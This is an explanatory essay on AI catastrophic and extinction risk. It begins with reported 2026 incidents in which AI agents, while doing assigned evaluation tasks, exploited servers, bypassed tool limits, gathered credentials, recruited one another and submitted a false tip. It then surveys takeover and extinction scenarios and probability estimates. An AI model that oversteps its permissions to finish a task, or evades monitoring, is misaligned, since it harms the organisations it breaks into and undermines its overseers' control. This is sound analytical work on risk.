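Some cases began without a request to hack anything. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described Claude models that ran commands on servers by exploiting basic flaws, submitted sensitive forms, reached data without the required token or payment, or got around limits on their own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, the model was trying to finish its assigned task and bypassed a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal and the behaviour significantly less severe than the break-ins.

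On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the job of inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, where the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a killing. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. The spam filter prevented any harm, but Anthropic took 81 days to detect the mistake and report it to the police, who first heard about the tip on 7 October.

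Axios reported that Meta had also admitted that one of its models hacked a real system during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies. With four developers affected, the problem is unlikely to come from one company's training methods or one badly built test. There are probably more cases than are known, since Anthropic's first search missed one and some victims noticed nothing.

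### Narrow goals and weakened defences

One can read these incidents as accidents caused by overeager agents. They were trying to finish the exercises they had been given, and Anthropic found no sign in its four cases of wider goals, cooperation between agents or attempts to hide. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, quoted by Fortune (2026), thought the intruder "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. An agent with such a goal has no obvious reason to keep control of its victims' computers once the exercise is over.

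Instrumental convergence is a claim about agents with modest goals as well as ambitious ones. Omohundro's example was a robot whose only goal was to play chess. OpenAI describes agents that stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access, information and credentials because these might be useful to the group. The thesis predicts this behavior when a narrow goal is hard to reach. The behavior also counts against Grace's suggestion that agents with short-term goals won't stop to gather resources, since these agents had at most a few days. Grace's point may still hold for agents whose tasks are possible, because those agents had much less reason to visit the message board.

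The test set-ups made success easier because the developers had switched off many of the safeguards that protect ordinary users, to measure what the models could do. OpenAI estimates that the instructions and controls used in ChatGPT can reduce its agents' tendency to break into other systems during these exercises more than a hundredfold. It also believes that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The Claude models got into their first three victims' systems with basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords.

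These are good reasons not to treat the incidents as a measure of how agents would do against a prepared opponent, but they give us less reason to expect that opponents will be prepared. OpenAI's staff had warnings in May and June and didn't act on them effectively. The company's estimate of what better monitoring would have done also assumes that somebody would have responded to the alert. An agent's relative power depends on the defences that people use, which may be much weaker than the best ones they have.

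The incidents at least served as warnings. OpenAI restricted access to the research model, paused some training, and in late August was still holding back its largest planned run of *reinforcement learning*, the trial-and-error training that had strengthened some of the unwanted behaviour. Carlsmith's version of the risk argument allows for this kind of correction, but it is hard to tell from a few months of evidence whether it will last under competition.

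No agent gained lasting control of anything. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials, and the damage was far less than the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's Power-Seeking premise. The agents were poorly placed for a longer struggle because the models ran on computers that their developers could switch off. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it could end the attack by stopping the tests. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has reported that any of these agents copied itself to computers elsewhere, which would have made it much harder to stop.

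## Whether an AI could cause human extinction

An AI could take lasting control of the world and leave most people alive, or kill most people and leave enough survivors for humanity to recover. A claim about extinction therefore needs separate evidence. As Sienicki and Sienicki argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), it has to explain both why nobody stopped the disaster and why no group of people survived it. Showing that an AI could start a war or cripple the world's communications doesn't explain either of these.

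### The RAND study

In 2025 Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, of the American research organisation RAND, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Vermeer described the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They studied whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction. They examined nuclear war, pathogens and changes to the climate as possible routes.

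The team judged nuclear war the least likely to kill everyone. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, they expected some people to survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as finding "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints" and cause extinction this way.

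Disease is more dangerous, but it would have to kill almost everyone to cause extinction. In a world of just over eight billion people, a pathogen that killed 99.99 percent would leave more than 800,000 alive. Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species, and to leave fewer than 5,000, a disease would have to kill more than 99.9999 percent. Having 800,000 survivors is less reassuring if they are scattered at random, since a city of a million would have about 100 of them and most villages would have none. But communities would cut themselves off once they saw what was happening, and an AI would have to find some way to reach them. The team could not determine whether disease was a likely extinction risk, and could not rule it out.

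Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but says it is unclear how an AI would help cause it. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the idea that people are too dispersed to die out than it is evidence that AI could cause extinction.

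An adversary could also combine methods, so that no single one had to reach everybody. If two disasters each killed 99.99 percent of people, and surviving one had no bearing on surviving the other, only about 80 people would be left. But the same remote communities would probably have the best chance in both, so the number would be higher. According to the report, a small surviving population would also be much more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe.

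Vermeer judges that causing human extinction would be very hard for an AI, though not impossible, and that none of the three routes could happen by accident.

### Four capabilities, and what AI systems can do now

The RAND team concluded that an AI would fail to cause extinction unless it had all of the following:

1. the objective of causing extinction
2. control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
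3. the ability to win people's help and hide its actions for long enough
4. the ability to keep operating without people

The goal of causing human extinction is the easiest requirement to meet, because a person could supply it. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), experts generally agree that Claude, Grok and ChatGPT aren't plotting to end the world, and the agents that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026 were mostly trying to pass tests. But language models take many of their goals from instructions, so a murderous user could try to give one this goal. Developers train models to refuse such requests, though the training is imperfect.

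The break-ins gave agents control of web servers and research computers, which is far short of controlling weapons or factories. People might give AI that control themselves. The RAND report considers a government that deliberately puts AI into its nuclear decision-making. The Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute warn in their *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) that people may lose effective control as they build AI more deeply into decisions, particularly when time is short.

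Today's agents have some ability to persuade and conceal. The agents that attacked Hugging Face recruited one another and went unnoticed for weeks, though largely because OpenAI's staff didn't act on warnings. To produce chemicals secretly on an industrial scale, an AI would have to deceive many people, including international monitors, for far longer. According to Axios, AI would have to get much better at hiding its actions and evading oversight, among other things, before it could cause a catastrophe of this kind.

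AI systems most clearly lack the fourth capability. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) describes a population of AI systems that would have it. Together with the machinery that supports it, this population could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Robots would have to run the power stations, repair the buildings, mine the raw materials and manufacture the chips. Cotra nevertheless thinks such a population could exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten.

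The journalist Timothy B. Lee disagrees. In Cotra and Lee's debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, he gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens. They disagree partly about robots. Cotra thinks poor software is the main reason humanoid robots aren't very useful yet, and that it could improve quickly. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate, especially the hands, and that robots break down too often and cost too much to repair. If manufacturers built 10,000 robots this year and doubled their output every year, the total would pass 100 million in 13 years, provided the early ones still worked.

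They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone who worked in the world's chip factories vanished, leaving only the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity could need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI systems to do much of this work, because it is profitable, and that the systems will be good at learning the rest by trial and error. Lee can point to delivery robots that worked well six years ago and still aren't everywhere. This is reasonable evidence that robots spread slowly when profit margins are thin, but weaker evidence about chip factories, where demand is far greater.

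An AI might control the world long before it could do without people. Lee thinks that a decade or more before robots can do everything, an AI could run a whole society by using cameras and earpieces to direct people, if they put up with it. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* also expects AIs to direct human workers before factories become fully autonomous. Lee thinks such a society would need tens of millions of workers, and the AI running it would have a strong reason to keep them alive.

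Cotra and the RAND team have different reasons for thinking that an AI would need to be self-sufficient. Cotra argues that AI systems that killed everyone too early would destroy themselves, but that would not deter an AI that didn't care about its own survival. RAND's reason applies even to such an AI, because once society began to collapse, the power and computers it ran on would fail and it could not go after the survivors.

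### An AI that is already in control

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) replies that RAND overlooked the most important route to extinction, in which an AI first takes control and could then kill everyone by any means and over any length of time. Taking control might kill relatively few people, since conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. The Netherlands, with a population of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people.

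RAND's choice of scope leaves this argument unanswered. In all three of its routes, people can still detect the AI, resist it and hide from it. With lasting control, an AI could remove some of the constraints that RAND relied on. The finding about nuclear war depends partly on how many warheads exist now, and isolation protects a community only until somebody searches for it. A reader who commented on the reply defended RAND for deliberately limiting itself to techniques that could kill everyone, and pointed out that loss of control doesn't make nuclear weapons any more effective. That is true, but an AI could still cause extinction by taking control first.

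The Observatory's argument also has a gap, because an AI has unlimited time only if it cannot lose control. Occupiers can lose control, as Germany did in the Netherlands after five years. Suppose an AI in power has a 1 percent chance each year of wiping people out, and people have a 2 percent chance each year of regaining control. Extinction then comes first in only about a third of cases, however long the struggle lasts. On this argument, extinction therefore depends on whether an AI could win and keep control against human opposition, which is the same question as in the achievement step.

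An AI that kept control might still let people live. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* guesses that a takeover by misaligned AI would lead to extinction about 25 percent of the time, and would kill about half of all people on average. The greatest danger, in its view, is that AI systems indifferent to people might ruin the planet for them as a side effect of expanding industry as fast as possible. But sparing people would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and require giving up less than a billionth of the resources the systems could eventually reach, so an AI that cared about people even very slightly might do so.

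Redwood Research based this guess on several smaller ones. It puts the chance that an AI would have at least this slight motivation at 85 percent, and the chance that the motivation would not be enough at about 20 percent, for instance because rival AI systems were racing to expand. Multiplying 85 percent by 80 percent gives a 68 percent chance that people are spared for this reason. After some adjustments, Redwood Research estimates a 15 percent chance of extinction through industrial expansion, about 4 percent from AI systems that actively want people dead, and 5 percent from the takeover itself.

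One commenter found the reasoning sensible but put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 percent, which would cut the 68 percent to 12 percent at most. Nobody has evidence that could settle the disagreement, since it concerns a very weak preference in systems that don't exist yet.

### Extinction that people intend, or that nobody does

If industrial expansion could kill everyone as a side effect, an AI could cause human extinction without aiming to. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts possible disasters into five categories by who, if anyone, intends to kill, and illustrates each with a story.

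| Who intends to kill | What happens in the story |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots gain legal rights and come to dominate the economy and politics. Farmland gives way to infrastructure for machines, and most of the remaining people starve. |
| States | Automated defences answer each border violation with a bigger attack, until the war is global. |
| Institutions | A robotics company at war with governments releases a deadly disease and tries to use its vaccine as a bargaining chip. |
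| Individuals | Terrorists rehearse an attack with AI in simulated worlds until they have removed its weak points. |
| AI | An AI wins a world war with human allies, builds an economy that doesn't need people, and then uses the survivors as raw material. |

Critch and Tsimerman count a disaster as intentional even if the killers meant to kill only some of the victims. They also define omnicide as the killing of all *or almost all* people. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would meet that definition but not RAND's definition of extinction, so the two studies can reach different conclusions about a scenario even if they agree on what would happen in it.

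In the stories about states, companies and terrorists, no AI has to achieve a goal of its own. People supply the intention and much of the access to weapons, and use AI for speed, planning or labour. Together, people and AI systems could have all four of RAND's capabilities even if neither had all four alone. Solving the problem of misaligned goals would not prevent these disasters, because the AI systems might be doing exactly what their owners wanted.

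The scenario in which nobody intends to kill anyone more directly challenges RAND's conclusion that extinction was not plausible unless somebody was seeking it. RAND may well be right about nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change, the three threats its conclusion is about, but that conclusion doesn't cover a world in which people starve because machines have outbid them for land.

That story has weaknesses too. It works only if nearly every government gives up control of its farmland and nearly every community fails to keep enough to live on. Its dates also look too early. In the story, humanoid robots become common from 2027 and reach about 2 percent of the combined population of people and humanoid robots in big cities, or about 200,000 in a city of ten million. Cotra put the number in production at only thousands or tens of thousands. The events could still happen in the same order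 but later, which would give people more time to notice where they were heading.

### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

Most of RAND's analysis concerns a deliberate attack. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls the usual picture of AI catastrophe *decisive*. It involves an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a single superintelligence, that leads to extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with *accumulative* risk, in which many smaller disruptions from different AI systems gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. None of these systems is an existential threat by itself.

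Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040. By then, AI-generated propaganda has made public debate almost impossible, badly secured household devices have given criminals a way to attack national infrastructure, surveillance has destroyed trust in governments, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. A cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. A healthier society might have recovered, but in this one markets crash, riots spread, and governments struggling with crises at home can't coordinate a global response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

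Supporting the hypothesis requires evidence both that AI damages society and that it does so faster than institutions can repair the damage. For example, if society starts with a resilience of 100, and each year disruptions remove 5 points while repairs restore 3, resilience falls to 40 after 30 years. A shock of 50 that society would have survived at the start would then cause a collapse. If repairs restored 5 points a year, resilience would stay at 100.

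Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future, and replies that the modern world is so interconnected that a local failure can quickly become global, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. This is a good reason to expect a wider collapse than in the past, but it gives little reason to expect extinction. The communities that depend least on global networks would lose least if those networks failed, and RAND found the same communities hardest to reach. Accumulative risk is therefore mainly a risk of permanent collapse, which would count as an existential catastrophe even if millions of people survived.

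A gradual process can still kill everyone. In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario of an unintended disaster, people lose their jobs, then their political influence and finally their food, without any single decisive event. The machine economy keeps growing while this happens. In Kasirzadeh's example, by contrast, the systems that everyone relies on break down. An economy that works well without people may be more dangerous to their survival than one that fails.

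### What a scenario can establish

A scenario is good evidence against a claim that something is impossible. RAND's hypothesis was such a claim, and the climate change route came close to refuting it. The failure to find a plausible nuclear route is weaker evidence, because the team that looked for one was small.

Scenarios also help identify bottlenecks, which are steps that a route to extinction can't succeed without. An AI with the goal of outliving humanity must be able to keep itself running without people, whatever method it uses to kill them, so Cotra suggests watching for AI systems that take steps towards self-sufficiency. Self-sufficiency is not a bottleneck for a war between states or an attack by terrorists, because neither requires the machines to keep running afterwards.

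A scenario can't supply a probability. If a route has five steps and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole route has about a 33 percent chance. At 30 percent per step, that falls to about 0.2 percent. The story reads the same in both cases, and extra detail makes it more vivid but also adds more things that have to happen. Sienicki and Sienicki decline to estimate a probability, and Critch and Tsimerman present their stories as possibilities that people can avoid. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman, in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), calls predictions that AI will soon kill everyone irresponsible, partly because he doubts that AI can sustain its own improvement without people. He is objecting to forecasts, so someone who shares his doubts can still accept that a route is possible.

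A scenario study also cannot count routes to extinction that nobody has thought of. The Existential Risk Observatory complains that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three known methods. Military planners who listed the ways to destroy a city in 1930 would probably have left out nuclear weapons, because nobody discovered nuclear fission until 1938. They would probably also have failed to foresee most of the vaccines and antibiotics that now protect people from disease, so a list of known routes can overstate the danger as well as understate it.

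## How probable experts and forecasters think it is

Anyone deciding how much to spend on preventing an AI catastrophe needs some idea of how likely one is. Some people estimate this by dividing the argument for catastrophe into steps, estimating the probability of each and multiplying the results. Others ask researchers, forecasters or public figures for a single number. Both methods depend on judgement, because there are no past cases to count.

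### Multiplying the steps of the argument

Carlsmith's original estimate for 2070 is the product of six figures, one for each premise:

65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% ≈ 5%

Each figure assumes that the earlier premises are true, so multiplying the first four gives a 13.5 percent chance that AI systems reach the trillion-dollar threshold for damage. The fifth figure, for Disempowerment, covers most of the achievement step. Carlsmith thought that systems which had already done that much damage were 40 percent likely to go on to disempower nearly everyone. A trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so people might still contain the problem, but they would be in a dire position if they had let it get that far.

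Open Philanthropy asked twelve people to review the report, and their overall estimates ran from 0.00002 percent to more than 77 percent. The table gives five reviewers' figures: those of Kokotajlo, Tarsney, Thorstad, the philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer from an AI research team. The last row gives the 2023 median estimates of *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records of predicting geopolitical events, whom the forecasting company Good Judgment recruited for the same task.

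| | Possibility | Incentives | Alignment Difficulty | Power-Seeking | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original report | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
| Software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
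| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |

Some reviewers gave a low total without being confident that people would win. Wallace and the software engineer both arrived at 2 percent, yet both thought AI systems would probably disempower humanity if the first four premises held. Their totals were low because Wallace doubted that anyone could build such systems by 2070 and the engineer expected people to correct the early failures. Among the eleven reviewers who gave a separate figure for Disempowerment, the median was 50 percent, slightly higher than Carlsmith's own.

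The superforecasters disagreed with Carlsmith most sharply about this stage. Substituting their 5 percent for his figure, with his other figures unchanged, lowers his overall estimate from 5 percent to 0.6 percent. Substituting Kokotajlo's 95 percent raises it to 12 percent. The superforecasters also gave only a 40 percent chance that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, but that is partly an ethical question, on which skill at predicting events is of little help.

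Carlsmith asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". When he tried low and high figures for every premise, the total ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending partly on his mood. His later revision to more than 10 percent was well within the range he had already considered. Multiplying the steps measures the risk poorly, but it helps show where people disagree. For example, readers could not have learned from Wallace's total of 2 percent alone that his doubts were mainly about timing.

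### Whether more stages mean a lower answer

Critics of this method call it the *multiple-stage fallacy*. If a cautious person never gives any premise more than 90 percent, the combined probability can't exceed 53 percent with six premises or 28 percent with twelve, however good the evidence is. Anyone can therefore make a conclusion look unlikely by splitting the argument into more premises.

When people estimate the probability of the later premises, they may also fail to imagine that the earlier ones have come true. In a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, alignment has turned out to be hard and governments have probably responded badly to warnings. Further failure should look more likely in that world than it does from today's, so people who forget this will make their estimates too low.

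The estimates show some signs of the problem. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to about 44 percent, well below his overall estimate of 65 percent. The superforecasters' medians multiply to about 0.2 percent, but the median of their overall estimates was 1 percent. This second gap could arise simply because multiplying medians doesn't generally give the median of the products. In a separate question, though, the same group put the chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200 at 6 percent, assuming that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. The longer period explains some of the increase, and the simpler question may explain some too.

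Carlsmith knew of the objection and restated the argument with fewer premises, but he admitted that this was a weak test because he was used to thinking in terms of six. He also replied, reasonably, that some events do need many things to go wrong, and that a short argument can hide this. A plan that needs ten things to happen doesn't become more likely when it is described in one sentence. He accepted that the total was a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false, and thought he might add a percentage point or two for this.

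In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates raised a different difficulty, that a single figure for each stage hides how unsure people are about it. Using a range for each stage, Bates reached a best estimate of about 1.6 percent and found that the risk was more likely than not below 3 percent. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the true probability of each of two stages is equally likely to be 10 percent or 90 percent. The product is then 1, 9, 9 or 81 percent, which averages 25 percent even though it is 9 percent or less three times out of four. Someone who has to choose precautions before they can find out which case is real should use the 25 percent average, so the finding that the risk is probably low is less reassuring than it sounds.

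### Counting the ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues start from the other end and ask how humanity could survive. They describe four "survival stories":

- *Technical plateau*: the science is too hard, so nobody ever builds extremely powerful AI.
- *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans the research.
- *Alignment*: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- *Oversight*: some systems have the goal of destroying humanity, but people reliably detect and disable them.

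Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. One of the paper's calculations is for an imaginary "alignment fan", who puts most faith in the third story. Each probability is conditional on the stories above it having failed.

| Story | Chance that it saves humanity | Chance that it fails | Chance that everything so far has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 10% | 90% | 90% |
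| Cultural plateau | 20% | 80% | 72% |
| Alignment | 50% | 50% | 36% |
| Oversight | 40% | 60% | 21.6% |

The last line of the table covers the achievement step, where systems with bad goals exist and people try to stop them. If the alignment fan became 90 percent confident in oversight, the chance of destruction would drop from 21.6 to 3.6 percent, and at 10 percent confidence it would rise to 32.4 percent. A reader who accepts everything else in the table could therefore put the chance of destruction almost anywhere between zero and 36 percent, depending on how likely they think people are to stop such systems.

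Cappelen and colleagues are pessimistic about oversight for three reasons. Every safety technique depends on something fallible, such as a tired supervisor or a faulty off switch. Small risks add up over the few thousand years the paper considers. And even if safety methods usually keep pace with AI, there will be periods when a new ability gets ahead of them. These are strong reasons to doubt that oversight alone would last for millennia, but weaker reasons to expect it to fail by 2070, so these results aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's.

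Differences of opinion about each story compound quickly in this method. A pessimist who gives each story a 10 percent chance of being true gets a 66 percent chance of destruction, while an optimist who gives each story a 90 percent chance gets one in 10,000. The pessimist thinks each story is nine times as likely to fail as the optimist does, but gets a chance of destruction 6,561 times as high.

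Cappelen and colleagues think the optimist's figures are unreasonable and conclude that the risk is significant, at 5 percent or more. They argue that someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80 percent chance must still give alignment and oversight together more than 75 percent to keep the risk under 5 percent. But 75 percent is not extreme confidence. The argument works better against people who dismiss the risk altogether, because keeping it below one in a thousand would take more than 99.5 percent.

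Dung objects that the list may leave out ways to survive, such as a world in which many misaligned AI systems hold one another in check. Listing only a few ways to survive can raise the estimated probability of doom, just as dividing an argument for doom into many premises can lower it. Adding a line for "everything else" doesn't help, because nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios they haven't thought of. Dung therefore treats the result as an upper bound. Arguments like Carlsmith's can leave out ways for humanity to be destroyed, so they give a lower bound. Dung recommends using both kinds of argument and treating a lower bound that exceeds the upper bound as a sign of error.

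In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept that the method gives an upper bound and are willing to add a fifth story, but doubt that the overestimate is large. They compare the problem to guessing whether a friend will come to a party. If you list the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter, it would be odd if the real reason were something else.

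The analogy is weak because we have seen many people miss parties but have never seen a civilisation survive superhuman AI. The arithmetic supports them better. If a fifth story had a 20 percent chance of saving humanity after the other four had failed, the alignment fan's figure would fall only from 21.6 to 17.3 percent. The fifth story would need a 90 percent chance of working in that situation to cut the figure tenfold.

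Dung's two bounds hold only if the estimates behind them are right. Kokotajlo's six premises give a "lower bound" of 44 percent, while the alignment fan's "upper bound" is 21.6 percent. Even if both covered the same period, a lower bound above the upper bound would show only that the two people disagree. Comparing the bounds is useful when one person calculates both for the same outcome and period.

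### Asking researchers and forecasters

Grace has led the best-known survey of AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. The 2023 round surveyed authors from six leading publication venues, and the median respondent gave about a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. DailyAI reported that between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, put the chance at 10 percent or more.

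The worry is common among people who build AI, but being good at building AI systems doesn't make someone good at predicting how governments, armies and markets would respond to them. Researchers who worry about the risk may also be more willing to fill in a survey about it, although Grace thinks misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, had 169 people debate one another over several months and paid them for accuracy and for changing other people's minds. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, AI experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and superforecasters put it at 0.38 percent. The debate hardly narrowed the gap.

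Both groups thought it about 90 percent likely that powerful AI would exist by 2100, so their eightfold disagreement was almost entirely about what would happen afterwards, including whether misaligned AI would achieve its goals. 80,000 Hours reports that the sceptics tended to expect gradual change and a resilient world, while the worried experts expected abrupt change. They also disagreed about how well humanity could coordinate. These are general beliefs about how the world works, and few facts about AI that emerged over a few months could have changed them.

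Newer results are harder to interpret. Organisers of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security surveyed its attendees that February, and 59 of them agreed to share their answers. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent, and their mean was 34 percent. These are leading thinkers on the subject, but hardly anyone who thinks the risk is negligible attends such a summit. The question also covered disempowerment, so the figure isn't evidence that opinion has risen from 3 to 25 percent since 2022.

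Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. This preference is compatible with almost any estimate of the risk. Someone who thinks the risk is 2 percent might want a pause, and someone who thinks it is 20 percent might oppose a pause because they expect the pause to fail.

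### Public estimates and what they rest on

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at more than 10 percent within a decade. CBS News covered the remark in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that the researcher Paul Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

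Axios collected estimates of *p(doom)*, shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe. The AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99 percent, Elon Musk about 20 percent, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, between 10 and 25 percent. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, gives no number but thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, put it at 10 to 20 percent, but told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

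The people in this list are guessing about different things. Some mean extinction, others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control, and many give no date. Details also get lost when others repeat the figures. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) complains, with some justification, that Hubinger's 10 percent sounds scientific but has no data behind it. But she then calls it the chance that AI will destroy us by 2030, which shortens his ten-year period to about four years.

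Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, give the fullest case for Hinton's view. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways:

1. By counting similar past events, as a car insurer does. Human extinction through AI resembles nothing that has happened before.
2. By deduction from a reliable model. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they know how the frequency of impacts falls with size, but nobody has such a model of technology and politics.
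3. By pointing to a good record of past forecasts.

The third is the most promising, and they use a thought experiment to show why it fails for rare events. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event. Forecaster G knows it too but never gives a figure below 1 percent, so G rates a one-in-a-million event 10,000 times too likely. To be 95 percent sure that F would score better, we would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts from each under one standard scoring rule and a trillion under another, far more than any forecaster has made.

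This is a strong argument against treating any of the published figures as measurements. Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest that the figures are probably too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. Their evidence for this is weaker. If we can't use records to judge whether 10 percent is too high, we also can't use them to rule out that the superforecasters' 0.38 percent is too low. Governments can't avoid the problem by ignoring the figures, since doing nothing about a risk also depends on a guess about its size.

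### What a record on AI progress is worth

Nobody can score forecasts of extinction, but many forecasts about AI can now be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored participants on 38 questions that had been settled by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters did equally well overall, and both beat educated members of the public, but both underestimated AI progress. The scores therefore give no reason to prefer the experts' 3 percent estimate of extinction risk to the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, or the reverse.

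Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looked at 18 months of forecasts about AI alone and found larger differences. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated it, and they did so slightly. Most forecasters expected AI to complete three-hour tasks with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026, and it did so in April.

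Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median answer was that AI would first solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd had estimated a 7 percent chance of AI doing so by the end of 2027. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

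Forecasters have sometimes done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for several 2025 benchmarks were close to the results. For FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40 percent and the result was 40.7 percent. The largest error was on a cybersecurity benchmark, where the forecast was 20 points too low. Todd had expected the best FrontierMath score to be 32 percent by the end of 2026, but it was 94 percent by September. Todd attributes such errors partly to assuming that a recent acceleration might not last.

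These misses bear directly on only one of Carlsmith's six premises, that powerful systems will exist by 2070. Raising the probability of that premise from 65 to 100 percent raises his overall estimate only from 5 to about 8 percent. The tournament participants already thought powerful AI was 90 percent likely by 2100, so misjudging how fast it would arrive could hardly change that part of their reasoning.

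Faster AI progress could affect the total more through the later premises. Carlsmith says rapid progress is a main reason people might fail to correct early failures, because they would have less time to learn from them. If faster progress also raised the probability of the Disempowerment premise from 40 to 60 percent, the total would be about 12 percent. A superforecaster who gave a low estimate because they expected gradual change should probably raise it, though nothing in the record shows by how much.

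The record also partly supports the sceptics. People have so far expected AI capabilities to arrive later than they did, but Todd and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effects on economic output or employment by now. Disempowerment would be a change in who controls the world, so predicting it may be more like predicting economic effects than predicting capabilities. However, slow adoption by businesses is poor evidence about systems that are trying to gain power without anyone's permission.

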